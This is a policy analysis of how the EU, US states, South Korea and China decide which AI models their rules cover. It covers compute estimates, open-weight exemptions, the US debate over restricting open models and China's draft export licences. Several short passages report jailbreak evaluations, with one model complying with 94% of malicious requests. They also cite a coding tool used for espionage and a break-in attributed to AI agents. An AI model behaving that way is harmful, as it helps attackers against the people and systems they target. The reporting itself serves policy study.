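The revenue test in both states determines how much a frontier developer must do, but not which models are covered. New York originally called a company a large developer if it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment replaced this test with California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. The change favours companies that give their models away. A start-up could spend $300 million of its investors' money on training,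 publish the weights and earn very little, and it would no longer count as a large developer.

Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that only hosts models is therefore not covered, whatever its size or revenue.

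South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the number to a presidential decree, which also uses 10^26.

The 10^26 FLOP threshold goes back to an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. In January 2025, Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* described a leaked draft of his administration's later export rule, which gave a reason for the figure. According to the draft, government experts agreed that the next generation of models would take about 10^26 operations to train and would make it significantly easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. The threshold therefore reflects a forecast about one generation of models, not a finding that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP.

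### China's three draft tests

China's commerce and science ministries proposed their tests on 16 October 2026, as part of a plan to license exports of advanced AI technology. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the changes a proposal on 3 December, after the consultation closed.

A model would have to meet only one of the three tests to be controlled. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) suggests that the size test would apply only to models trained on "important data", a legal category of sensitive information. But two law firm analyses, Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), treat training data as a separate ground for control. They are probably right,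 since both go through the draft entry by entry.

The compute test seems to have had little practical effect when the ministries proposed it. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 by 20 October. If the estimates are right, the American states' and South Korea's thresholds exclude every Chinese open-weight model released by that date, including Kimi K3. The EU's threshold covers at least the largest.

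The size test is the one that matters for Chinese developers now. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. It expects the next models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and others to join them. The Straits Times reports that in September Alibaba announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters. However, developers choose how many parameters their models have, so one that wanted to avoid the rule could stop at 1.9 trillion without giving up much.

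The ranking test is much vaguer. A model could qualify on its overall performance, a specialised ability, the number of calls it receives worldwide, its safety or the efficiency of its training. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms without naming any, and ChinaTalk points out that rankings often disagree. Counting calls could also cover a cheap, popular model that isn't especially capable.

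The ranking test also has a timing problem. Akin says the ranking that counts is the one at the time of export, but most models have no public ranking until people can use them. Kimi K3 rose quickly in the rankings, but only after its release, which is too late for a rule about whether to release it. The size test would have covered K3 anyway, but a smaller, unexpectedly good model could be online before anyone had ranked it.

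### Estimating training compute

The simplest way for a developer to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission gives the example of a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

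People outside the company rarely know the chip-hours, so they usually work from the model's design:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or parts of words. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

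Take a hypothetical open-weight model with two trillion parameters in total, of which 50 billion are active for each token. Its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (50 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU would presume that this model has systemic risk, though its training compute is only just above the EU's threshold. California, New York and South Korea would not cover it, because it was trained with about an eighth of the compute they require. It would also fail China's compute test but meet its size test.

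Size and compute tests give such different results because the hypothetical model has a mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has layers that contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. All two trillion parameters have to be stored in memory, but only 50 billion are used for a given token. Training a dense model of the same size on the same text would take 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 40 times as much and enough to pass every compute test in the table.

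Real models show the same effect. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Llama therefore took three times the compute of the hypothetical model, though it has about a fifth as many parameters. By contrast, if its name follows Alibaba's earlier practice, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, but only 95 billion are active. Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. The Commission's annex includes two small models trained on 36 trillion tokens each, which is already a lot.

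ChinaTalk argues that measuring models by compute makes mixture-of-experts models look weaker than they are, and that the total number of parameters is a better guide to China's best models. This is partly right, because the extra experts let a model store more knowledge. But total size makes these models look stronger than they are. A two-trillion-parameter model that uses only 50 billion parameters at a time will usually be less capable than a dense model that uses all two trillion, yet the size test treats them alike.

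The Commission's guidelines also give the formula, but only for certain dense models, and they define its first term as total parameters. A developer that applied this version to the hypothetical model would overstate its compute by a factor of 40. The guidelines' more general method, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, avoids this error.

They also allow an error of 30% either way. The developer of the hypothetical model could therefore estimate 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith and conclude that the model was under the EU's threshold. The developer would still have to keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission if the total turned out higher.

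### What reasoning models do to the count

Compute thresholds date from a time when developers improved models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. Reasoning models get much of their ability in other ways, and the tests capture some of these better than others.

Reinforcement learning adds compute after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. In principle, the thresholds can account for this. California explicitly counts this compute. The European Commission counts all compute that directly updates the parameters, and it treats everything a provider does to a model after pretraining as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider could therefore publish a model below 10^25 FLOP, pass that threshold through further training, and have to notify the Commission a year later.

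The compute a model uses to write out attempts during reinforcement learning probably counts too, even though most of the attempts may be wrong. The guidelines don't mention these attempts, but providers must include the compute for generating private synthetic data, even data they throw away, and failed attempts are very similar.

Compute thresholds can miss reasoning models because a modest amount of reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek later reported that the reasoning training took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with about 2.8 million for V3. This added only about 5% to the hardware time, so R1 stayed well below the threshold for the EU's presumption,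 and the Commission could cover it only by designating it.

Developers have since used far more compute for this stage. In July 2025, xAI described the reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as "pretraining scale". If the developer of the hypothetical model used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the model's total would double to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, still less than a quarter of the American threshold.

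A model can be more capable than its predecessor without using more training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, although GPT-5 was clearly better at mathematics and programming. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had concentrated on reasoning training for a smaller model. On Epoch's estimate, ranking the two models by training compute would put the weaker one first. OpenAI has not published either figure, and Epoch expected compute to rise again with later models.

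The EU and California thresholds count the computation used to train a model but exclude the computation used to answer questions, which leaves the weights unchanged. Majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is kept, can raise its score considerably, as in DeepSeek's tests of R1. A provider that submits benchmark results to contest the EU's presumption therefore shows what its model can do with a particular amount of computation, and a user with more hardware may get better results from the same weights.

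Distillation may be the most serious gap. When a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, the Commission doesn't ask it to count the compute used to train the large model. The developer does have to count the compute used to generate the answers, unless it makes them public, but this is tiny by comparison. If the developer starts from existing weights, it must also count the compute used to produce them.

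| Type of compute | Included in the EU's cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning updates | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded data | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the larger model used for distillation | No |
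| Training reward models, which score a model's attempts | No |
| Safety evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Answering users' questions after release | No |

The largest of DeepSeek's distilled R1 models shows what this means in practice. DeepSeek started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Even with Meta's training included, the result is below 10^25, and the five smaller versions are further below. (A company that modifies someone else's model also faces a separate EU test, which looks at how much compute the modification took.)

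New York's original clause was the only one of these tests written for distillation, but it would have missed all six models. R1 was far below 10^26 FLOP, and distilling the small versions cost far less than $5 million. The clause would have been better suited to a company that made and published a cheaper version of its own frontier model.

Distillation is limited in how much ability it can pass on. Small models can store less factual knowledge, and they tend to do best on the kinds of problem that appear in the larger model's answers they were trained on. But someone looking for help with a dangerous task may need only one kind of ability.

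### Compute or capability

Legislators still rely on compute, and its main advantage is that a developer knows the number early. The European Commission can ask for a notification before training starts, while capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. This matters most for open-weight models, because any decision has to be made before the weights are uploaded.

Compute is also hard to dispute, because a record of chips and hours leaves much less room for interpretation than the question of whether a model gives meaningful help with a pathogen. A threshold means that smaller developers do not have to prove their models are harmless. The Commission says it wants a test that is simple to check, and notes that compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure.

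Outsiders can't always check a model's training compute. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, but only the developer knows for certain how many tokens it was trained on or how much reinforcement learning it had. This is an advantage of China's size test, which is otherwise a cruder measure than compute.

The main objection to compute thresholds is that the relation between compute and ability keeps changing. The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations each year, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. The California Legislature acknowledges in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation. Many open-weight models come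 from smaller companies or are behind the frontier.

Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would have covered R1, but it would also cover many ordinary models, and their developers would then have to show that those models were safe. The EU has a better option because the Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks without a new statute. The Commission can also designate individual models, even ones trained with little compute.

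The alternative is to test capability directly, as the US federal programme does by using benchmarks to decide which models it covers. This should deal with mixture-of-experts designs, reinforcement learning and distillation, because it doesn't matter how a model acquired an ability. But the result depends on which questions the testers ask and how much computation they allow. A developer that doesn't want its model covered also has a reason not to try hard to find the model's best performance.

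The legal capability tests have a different weakness because they are relative. The EU compares a model with the most advanced ones, and the Commission says the bar will rise as capabilities increase. China's draft uses a top-ten ranking. Both approaches identify the current leaders, but a model that can help someone make a weapon is just as dangerous after ten better models have appeared. Open-weight models lag the best closed ones by months, so a relative test could miss an open-weight model that has just reached a level that worried governments when a closed model first reached it.

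The strongest arrangement would probably use compute to decide which developers must report early, then a fixed list of dangerous abilities to decide which models need stricter treatment. The EU has most of the legal powers for this but no agreed measure of the abilities. Until it has one, it will rely mostly on the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

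## Which duties fall away when a developer publishes the weights

Among the binding laws, the EU's AI Act reduces a developer's duties the most when it publishes a model's weights. The exemption mostly removes paperwork, and it does not apply to models in the systemic-risk category, which are the only models subject to the Act's safety duties.

### The EU exemption step by step

The Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and show the authorities this documentation on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

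Article 53(2) exempts developers of open-source models without systemic risk from both documentation requirements, and Article 54(6) exempts them from appointing a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* shows that legislators did not change these rules when they amended the Act in July 2026.

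To qualify for the exemption, a provider must first release the model under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use and change it, and pass it on with or without changes. The European Commission's guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and licences that require a separate agreement once a company has a certain number of users. A licence may still require people to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms.

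The guidelines allow some safety restrictions. Providers may verify who is downloading a model, provided they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A licence may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate. A developer can therefore prohibit weapons work without losing the exemption, although a licence term is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

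The provider can't charge for the model, even indirectly. Giving it free to academics while charging businesses counts as payment, as does offering it only on a website with paid advertising. Collecting personal data from people who download the model also counts, unless the provider uses the data only for security, such as checking identities to keep out criminals, and not for marketing.

It is less clear whether a provider can charge for hosting and keep the exemption. *Open Source and AI*, an analysis by the French consultancy inno3, warns that offering hosting services or a paid programming interface may disqualify a provider. The Commission's own examples are less strict. They rule out a provider that hosts the model exclusively and charges for access, but allow optional paid services as long as the model itself stays free and open. This matters to companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral,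 which publish weights and also sell access to their models.

Finally, the provider must publish the weights, information on the architecture, and instructions for using the model, including its abilities and limitations.

| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
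| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for non-EU providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, mitigation and incident reports | No | No | Yes |
| Protecting the weights from theft | No | No | Until publication, under the Code of Practice |

The Commission reasons that publishing a model already makes it transparent. This is true of the architecture, which anyone can work out from the files. But the files don't show which tests the developer ran or what it found, both of which the documentation would have covered. An official who wants to know whether anyone tested an exempt model for dangerous abilities has to ask the developer or run the tests again. The weights don't reveal the training data either, so the Act still requires a copyright policy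 and a summary of the training data.

Losing the representative may matter more in practice. Article 54, in the text that the Future of Life Institute publishes, lets the AI Office deal with the representative instead of the provider. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. A Chinese developer with an exempt model must still publish a training-data summary, but nobody in the EU has to answer for a missing one.

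The Act separately excludes open-source AI systems, meaning finished applications. inno3 considers this exclusion purely formal because it doesn't cover the systems on which the Act imposes duties, such as high-risk ones.

### Three kinds of model

Many university models are too small to fall under these rules at all. The Commission raised its guideline for general-purpose models to 10^23 FLOP after a consultation because it decided that smaller models from academics and non-profits were not typical of what the Act should cover.

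OLMo 2 is a harder case. The larger of the two versions that the Allen Institute released in November 2024 has 13 billion parameters and was trained on about five trillion tokens, which implies 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. The Act excludes models that developers use for research before placing them on the market, but its recitals count direct download as a way of placing a model on the market. OLMo 2 therefore probably counts as a general-purpose model, unless the institute can show that it developed the model solely for scientific research. Its Apache licence should still qualify it for the exemption, and the training-data summary that the Act still requires is easy to write because the data is already public. If the institute had chosen a non-commercial research licence, as academics often do, it would have had to provide the full documentation.

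Restrictive licences can also look permissive. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) grants the usual broad rights except to companies with monthly revenue above $20 million. Few companies are that large, but the clause would disqualify the model from the exemption for everyone. Llama 4 does not qualify either, because its licence sets a threshold of 700 million users. Meta's licence also withholds the model's multimodal rights from people and companies based in the EU, which is hard to reconcile with access for anyone.

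Mistral Large 3 shows what happens with a large European release. Mistral AI published it in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, after training it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. These have the same peak speed as the H100s in the Commission's example. At 50% utilisation, they would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 78 days:

3,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 × (78 × 86,400) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Training compute can also be estimated from the model's design. The model uses about 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters for each token, so it would cross the threshold after roughly 41 trillion tokens. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* lists no information on the pretraining data, so outsiders have no token count. Whether the model crossed the threshold could depend on whether its main training run lasted ten weeks or twelve. If it stayed below, Mistral owes a copyright policy and a summary, but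 if it went above, Mistral loses the exemption and the safety duties apply.

### Open models with systemic risk

Under the Code of Practice's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories release a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Their safeguards must be robust enough for the way they plan to release it, including against fine-tuning attacks. One suggested measure is to withhold the weights at first and monitor how people use a hosted version.

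If the risks are unacceptable, signatories must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. With open weights, only deciding not to release them is fully effective. The monitoring duty is more realistic, since a signatory can search code repositories, public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Publishing the weights makes the duty to give independent evaluators access easier to meet, because it is an accepted way of providing that access.

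Safety duties can come too late when the Commission designates a model after its release. It could decide that a model such as DeepSeek-R1, trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, poses systemic risk. The provider would then have to assess and reduce the risks of weights that thousands of people already had.

### The rule on models that people can already download

Signatories also agree to protect their models from theft and unauthorised access. This commitment ends for a model when its developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It doesn't apply if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

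The logic is sound up to a point, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free download. But the best open-weight model then sets the capability level at which security becomes compulsory, and each better release raises that level. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. If the same gap held for general ability, a closed model finished in January could become exempt between May and August. If an open model overtook every closed one, the Code would no longer require signatories to protect any model's weights.

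Companies would still have commercial reasons to guard their weights, and the Act itself requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. The larger worry is that one developer's decision can change other developers' duties. A Chinese company that has never signed the Code could publish the weights of a strong model and thereby free every European and American signatory with a weaker one from the Code's security commitment.

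The Code doesn't explain how to decide that one model is inferior to another, either. A closed model could be worse than the best open one at mathematics and programming but much better at virology. The safest reading is that a model must be weaker in every dangerous ability before its developer can relax protections against theft. To treat a model as "similarly safe" to an earlier one, signatories must compare benchmark scores and allow a margin for uncertainty, and the theft rule needs a similar requirement.

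### American states and Asia

California's SB 53 has no exemption for open models. It defines deployment to include making a frontier model available for others to modify or copy, which fits an open-weight release. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model, and a large developer must also have a published safety framework. As in the EU's Code, the security duty ends at release, because the framework only has to cover how the developer protects unreleased weights.

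New York's amended law takes most of its text from California's, so publishing the weights shouldn't exempt a developer there either. The version the legislature first passed was tougher because it forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have blocked an open release, but lawmakers moved to a law based mainly on disclosure. Neither state's law has much effect on open models yet, because few come near 10^26 FLOP.

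South Korea's AI Basic Act also makes no general exception for open models. It requires a foreign company to appoint a Korean representative once it passes thresholds for revenue and the number of users in the country. A company that only publishes weights could stay under all of them, so it might escape this duty much as it would in the EU, though for a different reason.

Exemptions for open-weight developers matter less in Japan and India, because neither country's framework carries penalties. India has also treated open weights as an opportunity. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, India's technology minister said the country would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, which would keep users' data in India.

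### US federal policy since 2024

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. Its report, which President Biden had requested in his 2023 executive order, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The agency proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and act if the risks became serious enough.

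The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted open models because they could spread American technology and values and help the United States compete with China. The NTIA had only tolerated open weights, because the case against them was unproven. The plan left the choice between open and closed release to developers and recommended better access to computing power for start-ups and academics.

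Kimi K3 tested that policy a year later. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, and that the administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models through distillation. According to the Manhattan Institute, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. Such sanctions would punish the alleged copying, but they wouldn't apply to a Chinese open model trained without distilling American ones, however dangerous it was.

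A January 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would ban imports of AI technology from China, and under its wording even downloading R1 might count as an import. In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring federal evaluation of the most advanced systems before release, regardless of the country they came from. Leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

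### The marginal-risk test

The NTIA based its advice on marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines, textbooks and other existing tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had developed the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). In their method, the assessor starts with a specific threat, such as a phishing campaign, and works out how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The assessor then examines the evidence of what open models add and how hard the added risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the result.

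Suppose that 1% of people who attempt a certain attack would succeed with textbooks and search engines. Closed models raise this only to 1.2%, because their safeguards block most of the useful questions. A new open model raises it to 1.5%, so its marginal risk is 0.3 percentage points. It would be wrong to blame the model for the whole 1.5%, or to call it harmless because some of the information was already in a library.

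In the example, the risk added by the open model also depends on how well closed models are protected. If attackers can easily get round their safeguards, closed models might already have raised the success rate to 1.4%, and the open model would add only 0.1 points. Evidence that closed models are badly protected is therefore some of the best evidence for open release.

The test has a serious weakness when assessors apply it to one release after another. If each new open model becomes part of the baseline for the next, ten models could each add 0.3 points and look acceptable, yet together raise the success rate from 1.2% to 4.2%. The Code's rule on theft has the same problem because it compares a model with the best one already online.

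California's law mostly prevents earlier AI models from lowering the bar for later ones. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model provides if the public can get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. But the exclusion covers only information, and a capable model might do more harm by correcting someone's mistakes than by telling them a fact. The best approach would be to set a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without any open model above a certain level, and measure the total change from there.

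Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues concluded in 2024 that there was too little research to measure the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. Models have improved greatly since then, so that conclusion now gives little support to either side of the debate over open weights.

### The dispute over restriction

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Kimi K3's release, a group of American and European companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The first version had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Mistral. *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* (Hindustan Times) reported nearly 150 a few days later, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reported 235 on 2 August. Google and OpenAI signed, though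 both sell mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not.

The signatories admit that developers cannot control weights after publishing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in models they can examine, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

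The signatories' evidence that open models help defenders more than attackers is mostly an analogy with open-source software. The analogy is weakest for misuse, the most important case, because people who misuse a model don't want its safeguards fixed. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in is a good recent example of defence, but one incident can't show that open models help defenders more overall.

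Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, makes a stronger argument. He is chief technology officer at Mozilla, which signed the letter. He argues that a company can cut off only its own customers, and that the dangerous people "were never customers". Most developers of the strongest open models are also beyond the US government's reach, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models. He is right that an American restriction would not affect those copies and companies. But some attackers are customers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool for espionage, and Anthropic closed the accounts it found.

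The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers government restrictions on open models more dangerous than the models themselves, because restrictions could reduce competition and give officials more control over access to information. It says open models had reached more than 90% of closed models' capabilities by January 2026, which makes them more useful but also makes misuse more worrying. Cato also wrongly names Claude as the attacker in the Hugging Face case, when OpenAI's agents were responsible, so its account of the incident is a poor guide to policy.

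Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He instead wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wants tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

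Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders. His main example is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. This difference in speed is plausible, and it is a problem for the software analogy. But we can't infer from it how much today's open models would help, or how many people have the skills and materials to use that help. He presents this part of the argument as a worry and says testing should settle it.

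Both sides have money at stake. The Hindustan Times notes that Nvidia benefits from having many small AI developers, who all need chips, while Amodei's proposals favour companies that already have computing power. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published two days before the letter, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who feared that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. These motives are a reason to check the evidence carefully, but they don't make either argument wrong.

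The effect of mandatory testing without a ban depends on what happens to a model that fails. The developer of a closed model can add a filter, restrict the riskiest features to approved customers and try again, but the developer of an open model has to build the protection into the weights, where users can try to remove it. If models must pass before release, the same test could keep many open models private while closed models with the same abilities go on sale. If they don't have to pass, the public learns that a model is dangerous, but nobody can withdraw it once the weights are published. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as one way to make open models safer. He also accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement.

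The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes giving American companies antitrust protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute bases its case largely on China's lead in open-weight models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. Among releases above 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese models had Apache or MIT licences, compared with 29% of the American models.

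Those figures show that developers like free and permissive models, but not that another supply of them would be safe. The institute also cites more relevant security evidence from a US government evaluation. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. In the same evaluation, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model. So a developer can publish weights and still take care over how the model behaves. However, the models were tested with their weights unchanged, so the results provide little evidence of how they behave after someone fine-tunes them.

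The institute accepts that its releases would have to be good enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and of little use to competitors who want to copy the company's best work. It believes such models exist, though the range may be narrow. That range could shrink if Chinese developers keep improving, because an American model would then have to be more capable to attract users, which would make the risk evaluation harder to pass.

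## China's proposed export licences for model weights

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, under which some developers would need an export licence before sending model weights abroad. The first part of the announcement is a draft list of additions to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. It was open for public comment until 15 November and was still a proposal on 3 December. The second part, which took effect on the day of the announcement, requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies.

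The catalogue dates from 2001. According to ChinaTalk, China has recently used it mainly to list technologies for processing or making rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where its dominance of production gives it leverage over other countries. According to The Straits Times, China also added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

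World Journal's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, said on 8 July that the Ministry of Commerce had spent the previous month meeting companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They discussed limiting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, including closed models, some open-weight ones and unreleased ones. They also discussed making it an offence under national security law to leak or steal core AI technology. Nothing was final, and Reuters' sources thought any limits might apply only to future models.

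The October draft is narrower than those discussions in that it would control the transfer of the technology but not access to the service. Foreigners could still use even the most advanced Chinese models over the internet.

### The registration duty

經濟通通訊社's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) reports that a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies must also register exports they have started but not finished, such as a model only partly delivered to a foreign customer.

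Registration requires a company to report the technology's recipient, destination, purpose and approximate value, but not to request permission. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim registration system, and thinks the ministries want better data before they decide what to license.

The rule on changes of control has a recent precedent. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore. The Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk expects similar deals to need an export licence under the new rules, even if the company moves its headquarters abroad.

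It is less clear whether a developer has to register before publishing weights. None of the listed cases mentions open publication, but a developer that uploads a model under an MIT licence permits people abroad to use it, which could count as licensing. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, and ChinaTalk suggests this may refer to open releases. The rest of the form doesn't suit open releases well, since a developer can't name the recipient or the destination when anyone in the world can download the file. Companies have to judge for themselves whether the duty applies, and a cautious one would probably register.

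### What the draft would prohibit and license

The draft covers 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. For AI, Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six proposed prohibitions and 17 entries that would require a licence. The main ones for models and agents are:

| Proposed treatment | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Export prohibited | Models trained on "core data" |
| Export prohibited | AI that generates malicious code and new variants of it |
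| Export prohibited | AI-assisted cyberattack technology |
| Export prohibited | High-performance agents made mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
| Licence required | Core technology of models that meet the compute, size or ranking test |
| Licence required | Models trained on "important data" |
| Licence required | Agents that meet set levels of performance in planning, using tools and operating systems |
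| Licence required | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |

Other entries cover chip design, memory chips, computing clusters and tools that detect AI-generated content. One entry, which ChinaTalk described as surprising, is about China's minority languages.

Under the draft, a model's core technology includes its weights, important checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training and inference more efficient. A company could therefore need a licence to share its training methods with a foreign partner even if the model itself never left China.

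The Ministry of Commerce explained its reasons in an official question-and-answer text, reproduced by the technology site ITHome as *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The ministry says that hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code against infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that it wants to keep AI under human control. These reasons explain the proposed bans on hacking tools fairly well, but they explain the tests for which models need a licence less well, because those tests measure compute, size and rank rather than what a model could help someone do. The ranking test even counts safety, so a model in the world's top ten for safety could need a licence for that reason alone, while a more dangerous model of the same size did not.

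These tests make more sense as protection for valuable technology. ChinaTalk classes the entries on frontier models, chips and clusters as mainly protecting intellectual property, and those on training data and cyber capabilities as mainly protecting the state. It adds that Xi Jinping doesn't separate these aims, and quotes a 2020 speech in which he tied protecting intellectual property to national security.

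### "Important data" is a separate ground for control

Chinese law treats some data as "important" because a leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. "Core data" is a smaller and more sensitive category. If the size test applied only to models trained on important data, as The Straits Times suggests, a developer could avoid it by not training on such data.

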